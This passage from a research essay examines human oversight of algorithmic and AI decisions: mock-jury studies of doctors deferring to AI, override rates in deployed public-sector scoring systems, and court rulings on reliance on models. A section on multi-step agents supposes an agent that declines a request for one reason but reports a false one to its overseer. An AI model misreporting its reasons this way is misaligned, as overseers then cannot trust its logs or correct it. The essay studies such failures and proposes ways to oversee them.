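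### The incentive to defer

Agreeing with the AI did little to protect the radiologist in the 2025 experiment unless jurors knew its error rate, while disagreeing with it left her 17 points worse off in the bleed case and 13.5 points worse off in the cancer case. The chemotherapy studies show a similar risk in rejecting standard advice, but not in rejecting nonstandard advice. These experiments include only decisions that ended in harm, whereas a radiologist who correctly overrules a false alarm has no injured patient to sue her and so gets no credit from a jury.

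In Penn State's account, Baird concludes that "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Radiologists may therefore order follow-up scans they think unnecessary, which would make patients anxious and raise costs for everyone. Deferring to the AI can also harm patients. If a radiologist accepts a false alarm about bleeding, a stroke patient could miss a drug that would have helped.

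Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, express the incentive as a calculation for a doctor whose AI gives no reasons. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *L* the doctor's cost if she bears full liability, and *S* her smaller cost if she shares liability with the manufacturer. If she agrees with the AI, she pays only when it is wrong, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *S*. If she disagrees, she pays only when it is right, so her expected cost is *p* × *L*. Agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *L*).

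Suppose full liability would cost her 100,000 euros and shared liability 50,000. Agreeing with the AI would then cost her less on average than disagreeing, as long as the AI is right more than a third of the time. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, agreeing costs her 5,000 euros on average and disagreeing 90,000. Even if she bore full liability for the AI's mistakes, agreeing would cost her less if the AI were right more than half the time.

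The calculation assumes that every mistake leads to a claim and that the doctor learns nothing from her own examination about whether the AI is right this time. If she can see that the AI has mistaken a fold of clothing for a tumour, its overall accuracy of 90 per cent is irrelevant. The incentive should matter most in doubtful cases, where a second, independent opinion is also most useful.

Some evidence suggests that doctors are more likely to follow an AI's result when they believe it will stay in the patient's file. In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with AI results that the researchers had made up. Eight of these results were false alarms. On those eight X-rays, the radiologists recommended needless follow-up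 51.4 per cent of the time without AI, 80.5 per cent when they believed the AI's result would be deleted, and 86 per cent when they believed it would stay in the patient's file.

Most of that increase occurred even without a lasting record, so fear of a lawsuit cannot be the main explanation. The further rise of 5.5 points is consistent with radiologists avoiding leaving evidence that they disagreed. But the analysis covered only five radiologists, and none could really have been sued.

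Surveys and interviews differ on how comfortable radiologists are disagreeing with a model. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, found that 21 of 65 radiologists who used a tool for detecting brain bleeds worried about their legal position when they overrode it. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* found that radiologists in a British hospital setting were at first wary of disagreeing with a program for chest X-rays but soon became comfortable doing so. They pointed out that they knew the patient's history and earlier images, while the program analyzed only one X-ray.

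Fear of liability can also discourage doctors from using a model. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), which interviewed ten physicians, notes that doctors who expect to be blamed however they use an AI system may ignore it and rely on their own judgement. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds in an economic model that doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being sued, and too much when it is high, because high liability leads the AI's maker to invest in accuracy.

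### How close the experiments come to a trial

Participants in these studies read a short story and answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate and hear experts for each side argue about whether a careful doctor would have trusted the model. Tacconelli and colleagues add that the physicians they recruited from four academic hospitals may lack the specialist and courtroom experience of the experts German courts appoint.

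For an older study, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial to 1,000 American adults, 655 of whom returned usable answers. The doctor in the trial either did or did not use the Alvarado score, a checklist for diagnosing appendicitis. Using the checklist made no difference to whether jurors found that the doctor had met the standard of care. But when jurors did find the doctor at fault, they punished doctors who had defied the checklist more harshly than those who had followed it.

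The team's earlier conference abstract on the same filmed trial, *DOES DECISION AID USE INFLUENCE MALPRACTICE VERDICTS?* (2006), also reported a penalty for doctors who ignored the checklist. Unlike the later account, it reported that the penalty extended to the verdict when the checklist indicated appendicitis. A checklist whose items jurors can read for themselves may also carry less authority than an AI system.

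The medical studies are also limited because they asked only about the doctor. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the organisation that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. A third gave the AI some of the fault. When the researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again, the AI's share often went to the victim and the user. Jurors who could blame only the radiologist may likewise have assigned her some of the fault they would otherwise have given to the AI or the hospital.

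### What a reason might change

The jury experiments vary error rates, the doctor's way of working and the advice itself, but none varies whether the AI explained its advice. Lima and colleagues varied explanations in their hospital stories, but no doctor in those stories acted on an explanation.

In theory, an explanation could reduce a doctor's incentive to defer to the AI. Wei and colleagues argue that a doctor regains control when she can review the AI's reasons as she would a colleague's, using her expertise to assess them. Blackman and Veerapen review an argument that a doctor who rejects an unexplained recommendation has no reasons to rebut. If the AI recommends a high dose because it has misread the patient's weight, a doctor who sees that reason can record the error and defend her refusal. Agreeing would also become legally riskier, because a lawyer could ask why she accepted advice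 based on a weight she knew was wrong.

A good reason would have the opposite effect on a doctor who disagreed. The closest thing to an explanation in the Brown team's work is a box that marked the suspicious region on X-rays in the pilot study. When the AI drew boxes on the X-rays it flagged, radiologists missed 20.7 per cent of the cancers it had wrongly called normal, compared with 33 per cent without boxes. The X-rays showing those cancers had no boxes, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images left radiologists more attention for the ones without. The sessions with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

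Nobody in that study judged the radiologists' responsibility. Jurors who saw that the AI had drawn a box around the bleed a radiologist dismissed would probably judge her more harshly than jurors who knew only that the AI had called the scan abnormal, because the box had shown her where to look. If the box was in the wrong place, jurors might be more lenient, even though the AI was right that the patient was bleeding.

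## Records of deployed systems and the dispute over the human in the loop

The mock-jury experiments used invented doctors, whereas public agencies have used programs to rate real people for years. An official usually makes the formal decision, and for some of these programs there are figures on how often officials depart from the advice. These override rates come from people with real workloads and supervisors, but they are much less informative about why an official agreed.

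### Officials who almost always agree

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. The program used 24 facts about each person, according to *Poland*, an account by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. Eight came from registration, including age, gender and disability. The rest came from an interview in which a clerk chose answers from a list. For example, when a person named their main obstacle to working again, the clerk had to record it as one of 22 options.

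The second profile covered about two-thirds of people and received most of the money. The third covered around 30 per cent, including many with a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. The clerk could accept or refuse the program's result. According to early statistics, clerks refused just under 1 in 100. They seldom refused mainly because they had too little time to look closely at each case, but they also worried about getting into trouble with their supervisors if someone later challenged the outcome.

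The program's quality does little to justify such a low refusal rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the program fell short of basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Clerks accepted 99 results in 100 from a program that many job centres considered useless, so their agreement is poor evidence that they believed the results.

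The statistics may also miss some disagreement, since a clerk who chose a different answer from the list of 22 might have changed the profile without refusing anything. In many offices the computer effectively decided, but in others the profile was only part of a wider assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected.

Mistakes harmed the unemployed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system could lead to discrimination, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. Unemployed people had no right to learn how the program reached its result or to challenge it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the scoring rules only after disputes with the ministry, one of which went to court. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system because the government,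 not parliament, had decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish it by the end of 2019.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that presenting the profiling as technical and scientific concealed a change in people's social rights. This resembles agency laundering, because the authorities had set up a system in which roughly a third of unemployed people would get little help, and a clerk then presented that choice to each of them as the result of an interview.

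Catalonia's prisons have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates several risks, including reoffending after release, and informs decisions about leave and parole. Its full version uses 43 factors and gives a rating of high, medium or low, which staff can change. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the rating matches the staff's own conclusion in 95 per cent of cases, "if not more", though this figure is not a published count.

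Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent returned to prison for a new crime within five years. The program missed 84 per cent of those who returned, or about 460 people. If staff changed 5 per cent of the ratings, that would be about 94 changes. Even if every change had corrected a miss, about 366 misses would have remained. The comparison is rough, because Camps was speaking some years ago and about the program's ratings in general, but it suggests that overrides at this rate could have corrected only about a fifth of the misses.

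More overrides would not necessarily have helped. Castillo Ocaranza, one of the two researchers, writes elsewhere that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. The program wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of those who did not return to prison. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the system by Dribia Data Research for the Catalan government, likewise found that its cut-offs favour few false alarms over catching more reoffenders. Most of its mistakes therefore benefit prisoners and put the public at risk, and staff who relied more on their own judgement might have kept more people in prison who would not have reoffended.

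According to AlgorithmWatch, a prisoner with a mistaken high rating would find it very difficult to appeal against the program's output, since judges regard the prison administration as having made the decision. Staff are meant to use their own judgement, but Singh and Castillo also mention reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and justified the change, and prosecutors later cited the original score to oppose release.

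Spain's police use another program, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him. It assigns one of five risk levels, each with particular protective measures. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, cites a 2022 audit by Eticas, which found that officers changed about 5 per cent of ratings. Officers could only raise a rating, and had to justify doing so in an additional report.

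An officer therefore had some control over a rating that was too low, the mistake most likely to get a woman killed, but none over a rating that was too high. However, officers often had poor information. More than 80 per cent of the women interviewed for the audits had struggled to understand the questionnaire because of their shock or fear when they reported the violence. Martínez Cristóbal reports that a significant share of later killings involved women whose cases the program had classed as inactive or without risk.

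Because officers have to justify only disagreement, one who accepts a rating can close the file, while one who raises it has more to write and will have to defend his own reasoning if someone objects. An explanation on the screen could widen this difference by giving officers a ready-made reason to agree. A police force could require a sentence of justification either way, but officers short of time might copy the program's reason.

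### Officials who followed a wrong result, and officials who noticed

Before Randal Quran Reid was wrongfully arrested over a false face-recognition match, Detroit police had made a similar mistake. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the Detroit arrest as the first known case in the United States. Police arrested a Black man solely because of a clearly incorrect match. The companies that produced the system blamed the officers for following an inappropriate process. Detroit's police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

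A face-recognition match gives no reasons, but an officer can usually spot an obvious mistake without them by comparing the two faces herself and looking for other evidence. This makes the detective harder to excuse than the Herbert who saw only "Not recommended". But officers may not know how sceptical to be. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

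According to Green, the Detroit police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to use poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. Green concludes that the chief and vendors were more substantively responsible for the arrest than the officers. This seems right about the decision to use the system, but if blame is not a fixed quantity, that decision does not lessen the detective's own failure, and the arrested man could reasonably complain about both.

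When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports possible child abuse or neglect, a program estimates how likely it is that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Staff see this estimate as a score and decide whether to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

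Staff did this without a list of reasons for the score. They could probably do so because they had other information about the family, including what the caller had just alleged, so a very low score beside a serious allegation would have looked odd. These were also faults in particular scores. Staff might find it much harder to notice a bias that affected every score, because no single score would stand out.

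### What override rates can show

| System | What the official saw | Departures from the advice | Obstacles to departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | One of three profiles | Just under 1% | Lack of time, fear of supervisors |
| RisCanvi | High, medium or low risk | 5% or less, by an official's estimate | Prosecutors could still cite the original score |
| VioGén | One of five levels of risk | About 5% | Upward changes only, with a written report |
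| Face recognition in Detroit | A possible match | No rate available | None reported |
| Allegheny | A risk score | More common when the score was wrong | A supervisor's approval in some cases |

The officials in these cases mainly had a result, without an explanation of why the program had reached it for that person. Spain's prisons also use an older tool whose reasoning is easier to see. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) describes a table of ten risk factors, commissioned from a psychologist in 1993. The table classes foreign prisoners without ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factor. More than 200 court rulings cited the table in 2024.

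Anyone who reads the table can see that it counts against foreigners, yet it has remained in use for three decades. This is some evidence that being able to read the reason for a questionable rating does not by itself lead people to reject the rating. But a judge can cite a rating either to agree or to disagree with it, and a count of citations does not show which.

Comparing these systems reveals very little about the effect of explanations, because the systems differ in what they predict, how accurate they are, how much time officials have and what happens to those who disagree. Allegheny's staff saw no reasons and noticed mistakes, while Polish clerks accepted nearly everything, so factors other than explanations clearly matter a lot. A better test would introduce explanations in some Catalan prisons a year before the others and compare how staff in both groups treated correct and incorrect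 ratings.

Even a precise override rate does not distinguish careful review from random changes. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 files with a program that is wrong about 100 of them, and each office changes 50 results, an override rate of 5 per cent. The first office reads the files carefully, so 45 of its changes correct a mistake and 5 introduce one, leaving 60 errors. The second picks files at random, so on average it corrects 5 mistakes and introduces 45, leaving 140 errors.

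The rate also counts everyone who agreed in the same way, whatever their reasons. One clerk may have read the file and reached the same conclusion, a second may have trusted the program for good reasons, and a third may have been afraid of her supervisor. They deserve different amounts of blame if the result was wrong, but the record shows the same click for all three. An agency would learn more by recording each official's opinion before showing the program's output, and by checking a sample of cases where the two matched.

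### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green reviewed 41 policies and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assign people a job they cannot reliably do.

An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having someone approve every result without reading it. Green argues that the second kind fails because people are bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm. Police have deferred to mistaken matches, while American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial. Judges have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so discretion has sometimes added bias.

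Policies of the third kind usually expect officials to understand how the system works, often with the help of explanations. Green replies that explanations have not improved people's use of algorithmic predictions and can increase their trust in wrong ones, even when the explanation does not reflect how the algorithm works. That was a fair summary of the experiments he cites. Later evidence is more mixed, since explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task. But few of the decisions in these records have an answer that an official could check when deciding.

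He also draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. This is difficult, but a person who is less accurate overall can still catch particular mistakes if she has information that the algorithm lacks, as Allegheny's staff seem to have done. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but gives it little weight against the rest of the evidence.

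His second objection is that requiring human oversight reassures the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame. They can praise the algorithm for being better than people and, when it fails, point out that a person was supposed to check it. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

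Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification for public review and approval. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that is so unreliable that officials must override it frequently. Under his proposal, Poland's labour ministry would have had to show that clerks with a few minutes for each person could correct a wrong profile. That would have put the burden on the people who chose the system and set the workload.

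Even under the proposal, agencies will approve some systems that later go wrong, so the question of how much blame the clerk deserves for accepting the result would remain. Green's evidence about what people can usually do is relevant because it is harder to blame someone for failing at a task that nearly everyone fails. But that evidence is about averages, and an individual official may have noticed the mistake and let it pass.

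### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators who are blamed for systems they barely control to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the institution behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

Calling an operator a moral crumple zone implies that other people blamed her and that she had too little control or knowledge to deserve it. The Detroit case clearly meets the first condition, since the vendors and the chief both blamed the officers. It meets the second only in part, because the officers could have looked for more evidence before making an arrest. The Polish clerks had much less opportunity to check. They feared blame if someone later questioned a decision, but AlgorithmWatch does not report that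 anyone punished them for accepting bad profiles.

Martínez Cristóbal gives two accounts of the danger that are hard to reconcile. He argues that human oversight transfers all legal and disciplinary responsibility to the worker who approves the result. He also argues that officials defer to programs to protect themselves, because when a program is wrong, others treat the harm as a failure of the protocol or a statistical error. If approving a result left officials with all the responsibility, deferring would give them little protection.

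Both patterns may occur at different times. In ordinary work, a supervisor has no reason to question an official who followed the procedure. After a scandal, the institution may blame the person who approved the result to avoid criticising its own choice of system. If so, officials might defer to the system because they think mostly about their supervisor and seldom about a scandal. The available records can't establish this, since they rarely show what happened to individual officials after a mistake.

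An explanation could make a crumple zone worse, because the official can no longer say that nobody told her why the program reached its result. The institution can reply that the reasons were on her screen, even if they were false or she had no time to read them. Participants in the drone experiment who had only one option felt less responsible than the others, but an employer could still produce a log with their names on it.

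### Conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers have tried to specify when oversight would work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose that the person overseeing a system needs four things:

- enough causal power over the system and its effects
- suitable access to the relevant facts about the situation
- self-control, so that she can act on her own judgement
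- intentions that fit the role

They argue that someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for what happens. If so, designing oversight that works is largely the same task as making it fair to blame the overseer. An agency that denies its staff the means to catch mistakes also weakens its grounds for blaming them when they miss one.

The Polish clerk formally met the first condition, because she could refuse a profile and so change what help a person could apply for. But she could not create more help for people in the third profile, and refusing a profile could get her in trouble with her supervisor. Her access to the facts was uneven. She had met the person and might have noticed an ability that none of the 22 options captured. But until Panoptykon published the scoring rules, she may have had no way to know how much each answer counted. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin,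 reports that the mechanism confused both clerks and unemployed people.

Self-control is harder to judge from the record. A tired or hurried clerk may press the button even though she knows she ought to look again. Her intentions would also depend on what her employer rewarded. The ministry wanted the clerk to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres to make decisions more uniformly. A clerk who took the second aim seriously would have seen refusals as something to avoid.

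An explanation could have improved only her access to the facts. Suppose the screen had accurately shown that a person was in the third profile mainly because he lived in a village far from any employer. If she knew that he had just arranged a lift to town, she would have had a good reason to reject the result. But she would still have had the same queue and supervisor. If she had accepted the profile anyway, she could not have pleaded ignorance, so the explanation might have made her more blameworthy without making her much more likely to help him.

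RisCanvi's staff could easily have had much better access to the program's workings, because parts of it are very simple. The audit by Dribia Data Research sets out the short rule for predicting violence inside prison. A convicted prisoner starts with −3 points. A history of violence, bad conduct in prison, and problems with drugs or alcohol each add 3, and lack of money adds 2. The cut-off for high risk is 5. A convicted prisoner with a history of violence and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, which is low.

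A complete explanation of this rating would fit in one line, but Singh and Castillo say that prisoners and staff typically cannot see the scoring rule behind such assessments. The program was opaque to them because nobody had shown them the rule, which was simple enough to follow.

The audit recommends replacing the program with a more complex model and using SHAP to show staff which factors mattered most in each case, so that they could disagree on good grounds. Singh and Castillo found that a simple scoring system predicted reoffending about as well as that kind of model. This is a reason to prefer the simple system, since staff could read its actual rule instead of an estimate of what influenced the complex model.

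Even a simple rule can be a false explanation if the system uses a different one. One of RisCanvi's short tests predicts whether a prisoner will escape or break the terms of leave. Dribia found that the test's documentation gave a cut-off of 3.20, but the code that the prisons were running used 0.97. A member of staff who had studied the documentation would have misunderstood some of the ratings on her screen, with good reason to think she understood them.

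In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several reasons to involve a person in a decision. The person can correct mistakes, justify the decision, treat those affected with dignity, slow the process down, or be someone whom others can hold accountable. These roles need different skills and resources, but lawmakers often require a human without choosing a role.

The Polish clerks were poorly placed to correct mistakes, but they could still listen to people and explain what help was available. A clerk who did this well might have treated unemployed people with dignity while leaving every wrong profile in place. Judging her by her override rate would overlook this, but it would be equally misleading for the ministry to cite her kindness as evidence that someone was checking the results.

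Being accountable is the most troubling role for a person to have alone. An agency could appoint someone with no real power to change anything, just to put a name on each decision, and so deliberately create a moral crumple zone. Sterz and colleagues' conditions imply that such a person would not be responsible for the outcome, whatever her contract said.

### Overseeing agents that take many steps

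In all of these systems, the official had at least one result to accept or reject. AI agents, by contrast, pursue a goal through many small actions and may finish before anyone looks. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every action would take up the time the agent was supposed to save her, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she could miss harms that build up gradually and become visible only afterwards.

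Suppose an agent takes 320 actions in a day and 3 of them are harmful. A reviewer who spent one minute on each action would need over five hours. If she instead checked 20 at random, she would have only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the harmful ones. She could read the agent's summary in a few minutes, but she would then depend on the agent to recognise which actions she would object to and include them.

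Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of their oversight before the agent starts. The head of the group would set out rules, values and limits, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. She might tell it never to share unpublished results and to refer every message from a journalist to her. She would still intervene during the work when one of her conditions applied. Afterwards she would inspect the logs and the agent's justifications, then revise the instructions.

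Part of this comes from research on supervising automated machinery, which divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Over long periods, people are worst at monitoring, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Moving effort into planning and learning therefore makes sense even for someone with plenty of time to watch.

The later inspection is less reliable than it looks, because the agent's written justifications can omit what actually influenced its decisions. If it declined a student's request because of something in an old email but reported that the calendar was full, the head of the group might see nothing to correct. She could check that explanation against the calendar, which is a good reason to keep logs of what the agent read and did as well as its explanations.

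The proposal also changes what the person answers for. On Baum and colleagues' account, the head of the group must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They distinguish failures in how the instructions are specified, how they are translated into a form the agent can use, how the agent follows them, and how its work is inspected afterwards. If she forgot to mention journalists, the failure was in her instructions. If she mentioned them and the agent answered one anyway, she must still explain herself to whoever was harmed, but the fault may lie with the company that built the agent.

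This arrangement is fair to someone who writes her own instructions and can stop using the agent. It is less fair to an employee. Suppose a bank gave the loan officer an agent that gathered documents, questioned applicants and refused loans under rules her managers had written. Each evening, the bank asked her to approve a summary of the agent's decisions. The managers would have had most of the opportunity to take precautions, but her signature would be on the summary, and a refused applicant who asked who had decided would probably hear her name.

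## What statutes and courts say about people who rely on a model

A refused applicant who hears the officer's name knows whom to ask for an answer, but whether anyone owes him money or faces a penalty depends on who had a legal duty to him and what that duty required. Explanations can affect such duties. For example, a readable explanation can exempt American medical software from regulation, and a refused borrower in the European Union (EU) may have a right to one. Courts have been much less willing to excuse people for relying on a model's advice, whether or not it came with an explanation.

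### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors choose a treatment. Congress narrowed this power in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Two law firms summarise the test, in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

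1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she is not meant to rely mainly on the recommendation itself.

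The first criterion rules out tools that read scans, so the systems that flagged brain bleeds in the mock-jury experiments would be devices no matter how good their explanations were. A program that recommends a chemotherapy dose from a patient's records could be exempt if it meets the fourth criterion. If it shows only "900 milligrams", the doctor can accept or ignore the figure but cannot review it. If it also shows the patient's weight and kidney results and the guideline it applied, the doctor can work out the dose herself and may notice that the weight is wrong.

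The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the criteria and replaced guidance from 2022. The FDA reissued it on 29 January 2026, about three weeks after the first version. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency now more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should tell the professional what is known and unknown about the patient, so that she can apply her own judgement.

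Allowing a single recommendation may encourage reliance, because a doctor can simply accept one treatment but would have to choose among three. A clear explanation of the basis for the recommendation makes up for this only if the doctor reads it.

The exemption moves part of the burden of catching mistakes from the maker to the doctor, because the maker no longer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices and the doctor's own review becomes the main safeguard. If she misses an error visible on her screen, the patient can still sue the maker, but the maker can reply that it designed the product for a professional who would check. The doctor would struggle to argue that she couldn't check, since the software is exempt only on the assumption that she could.

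This arrangement is fair if doctors can check the recommendation. But the fourth criterion concerns the software's purpose, so a screen that a careful doctor could review in five minutes may meet it even on a ward where no doctor has that much time. If the basis shown on the screen was not what produced the recommendation, a doctor could also find it hard to prove in court that the explanation had misled her.

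### Relying on a model as an excuse

Lawyers, more than any other group, have tested whether relying on a model is an excuse, by filing documents that cited court decisions a chatbot had invented. Leib and colleagues cite press reports of fines from $1,000 to $15,000 for lawyers who relied on AI, though the highest figure was one judge's recommendation.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had cited was real, and was told that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. This gave him a reason to believe the decision existed, but the reason came from the same source as the mistake, and he could have checked it by searching one of those databases. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI tools but held that they must make sure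 their filings are accurate. The fine also reflected the fact that the lawyers stood by the decisions when the court questioned whether they existed.

On most views of culpable ignorance, the lawyers were also to blame, because they knew that courts rely on citations and could have checked theirs in minutes. A loan officer is less able to check a risk score, because she cannot look up whether an applicant would have repaid.

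In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable to a customer who had relied on wrong information from its chatbot. He had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

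The customer and the New York lawyers both believed a chatbot without checking, but the outcomes differed because a lawyer has a duty to verify what he files, while a customer may reasonably expect a company's website to describe its own fares correctly. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but it offers a simple answer to whether a chatbot can vouch for anything. The airline had put the chatbot on its website to inform customers, so the airline had to defend what the chatbot told them.

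California has written a similar principle into statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither the bank nor the company that built its model could defend a lawsuit by saying that the system made the decision. They would not be automatically liable, because they could still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. Similarly, the maker of Matthias's adaptive lift could not blame the lift, but it could still try to show that nobody could have predicted the executive's half-hour wait. The statute therefore rules out one argument for a responsibility gap but leaves courts to resolve most of the underlying problem.

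Courts have also had to decide how far judges may rely on a model. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges that included fleeing an officer. The state said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before his sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program's developer kept the method secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed the facts about him.

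In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let Loomis's sentence stand but limited how judges may use scores that predict reoffending. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that a judge may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge may consider them as one factor in diverting offenders from prison, deciding whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and setting the terms of that supervision. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the scores must also come with warnings about their limitations. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the scoring program's maker, equivant, explains that Loomis lost because the sentencing judge had given independent reasons that supported the same result.

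The court accepted an unexplained score on the condition that the judge could explain the sentence without it. This resembles Buijsman's proposal to give opaque systems a supporting role, and it keeps the judge answerable to the defendant. But it also makes the score hard to challenge, because if a defendant later proves that his score was wrong, the state can reply that the sentence rested on other reasons. The warnings do little to help, because they apply equally to every score, so a judge can't use them to identify which scores are wrong.

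### When the score counts as the decision

In the cases so far, courts looked for the person or company that had used the model. When people rely heavily on a model's output, a court can also treat that output as the decision, which puts legal duties on whoever produced the output.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

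This left OQ with nobody to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would not reveal how it had calculated the score, and the lender generally did not know. The lender could attribute the refusal to the score, while SCHUFA could say that the lender had made the decision.

The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued that a score is not a decision. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise the agency could avoid the rules by describing its work as preparation, and the applicant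 could not get an explanation from anyone.

An agency may therefore produce such scores only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

The judgment makes how people like the loan officer use scores legally important. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a lender could show that its officers often departed from the score, the score might not count as the decision. Override rates like those reported from Poland and Catalonia could then become evidence in court.

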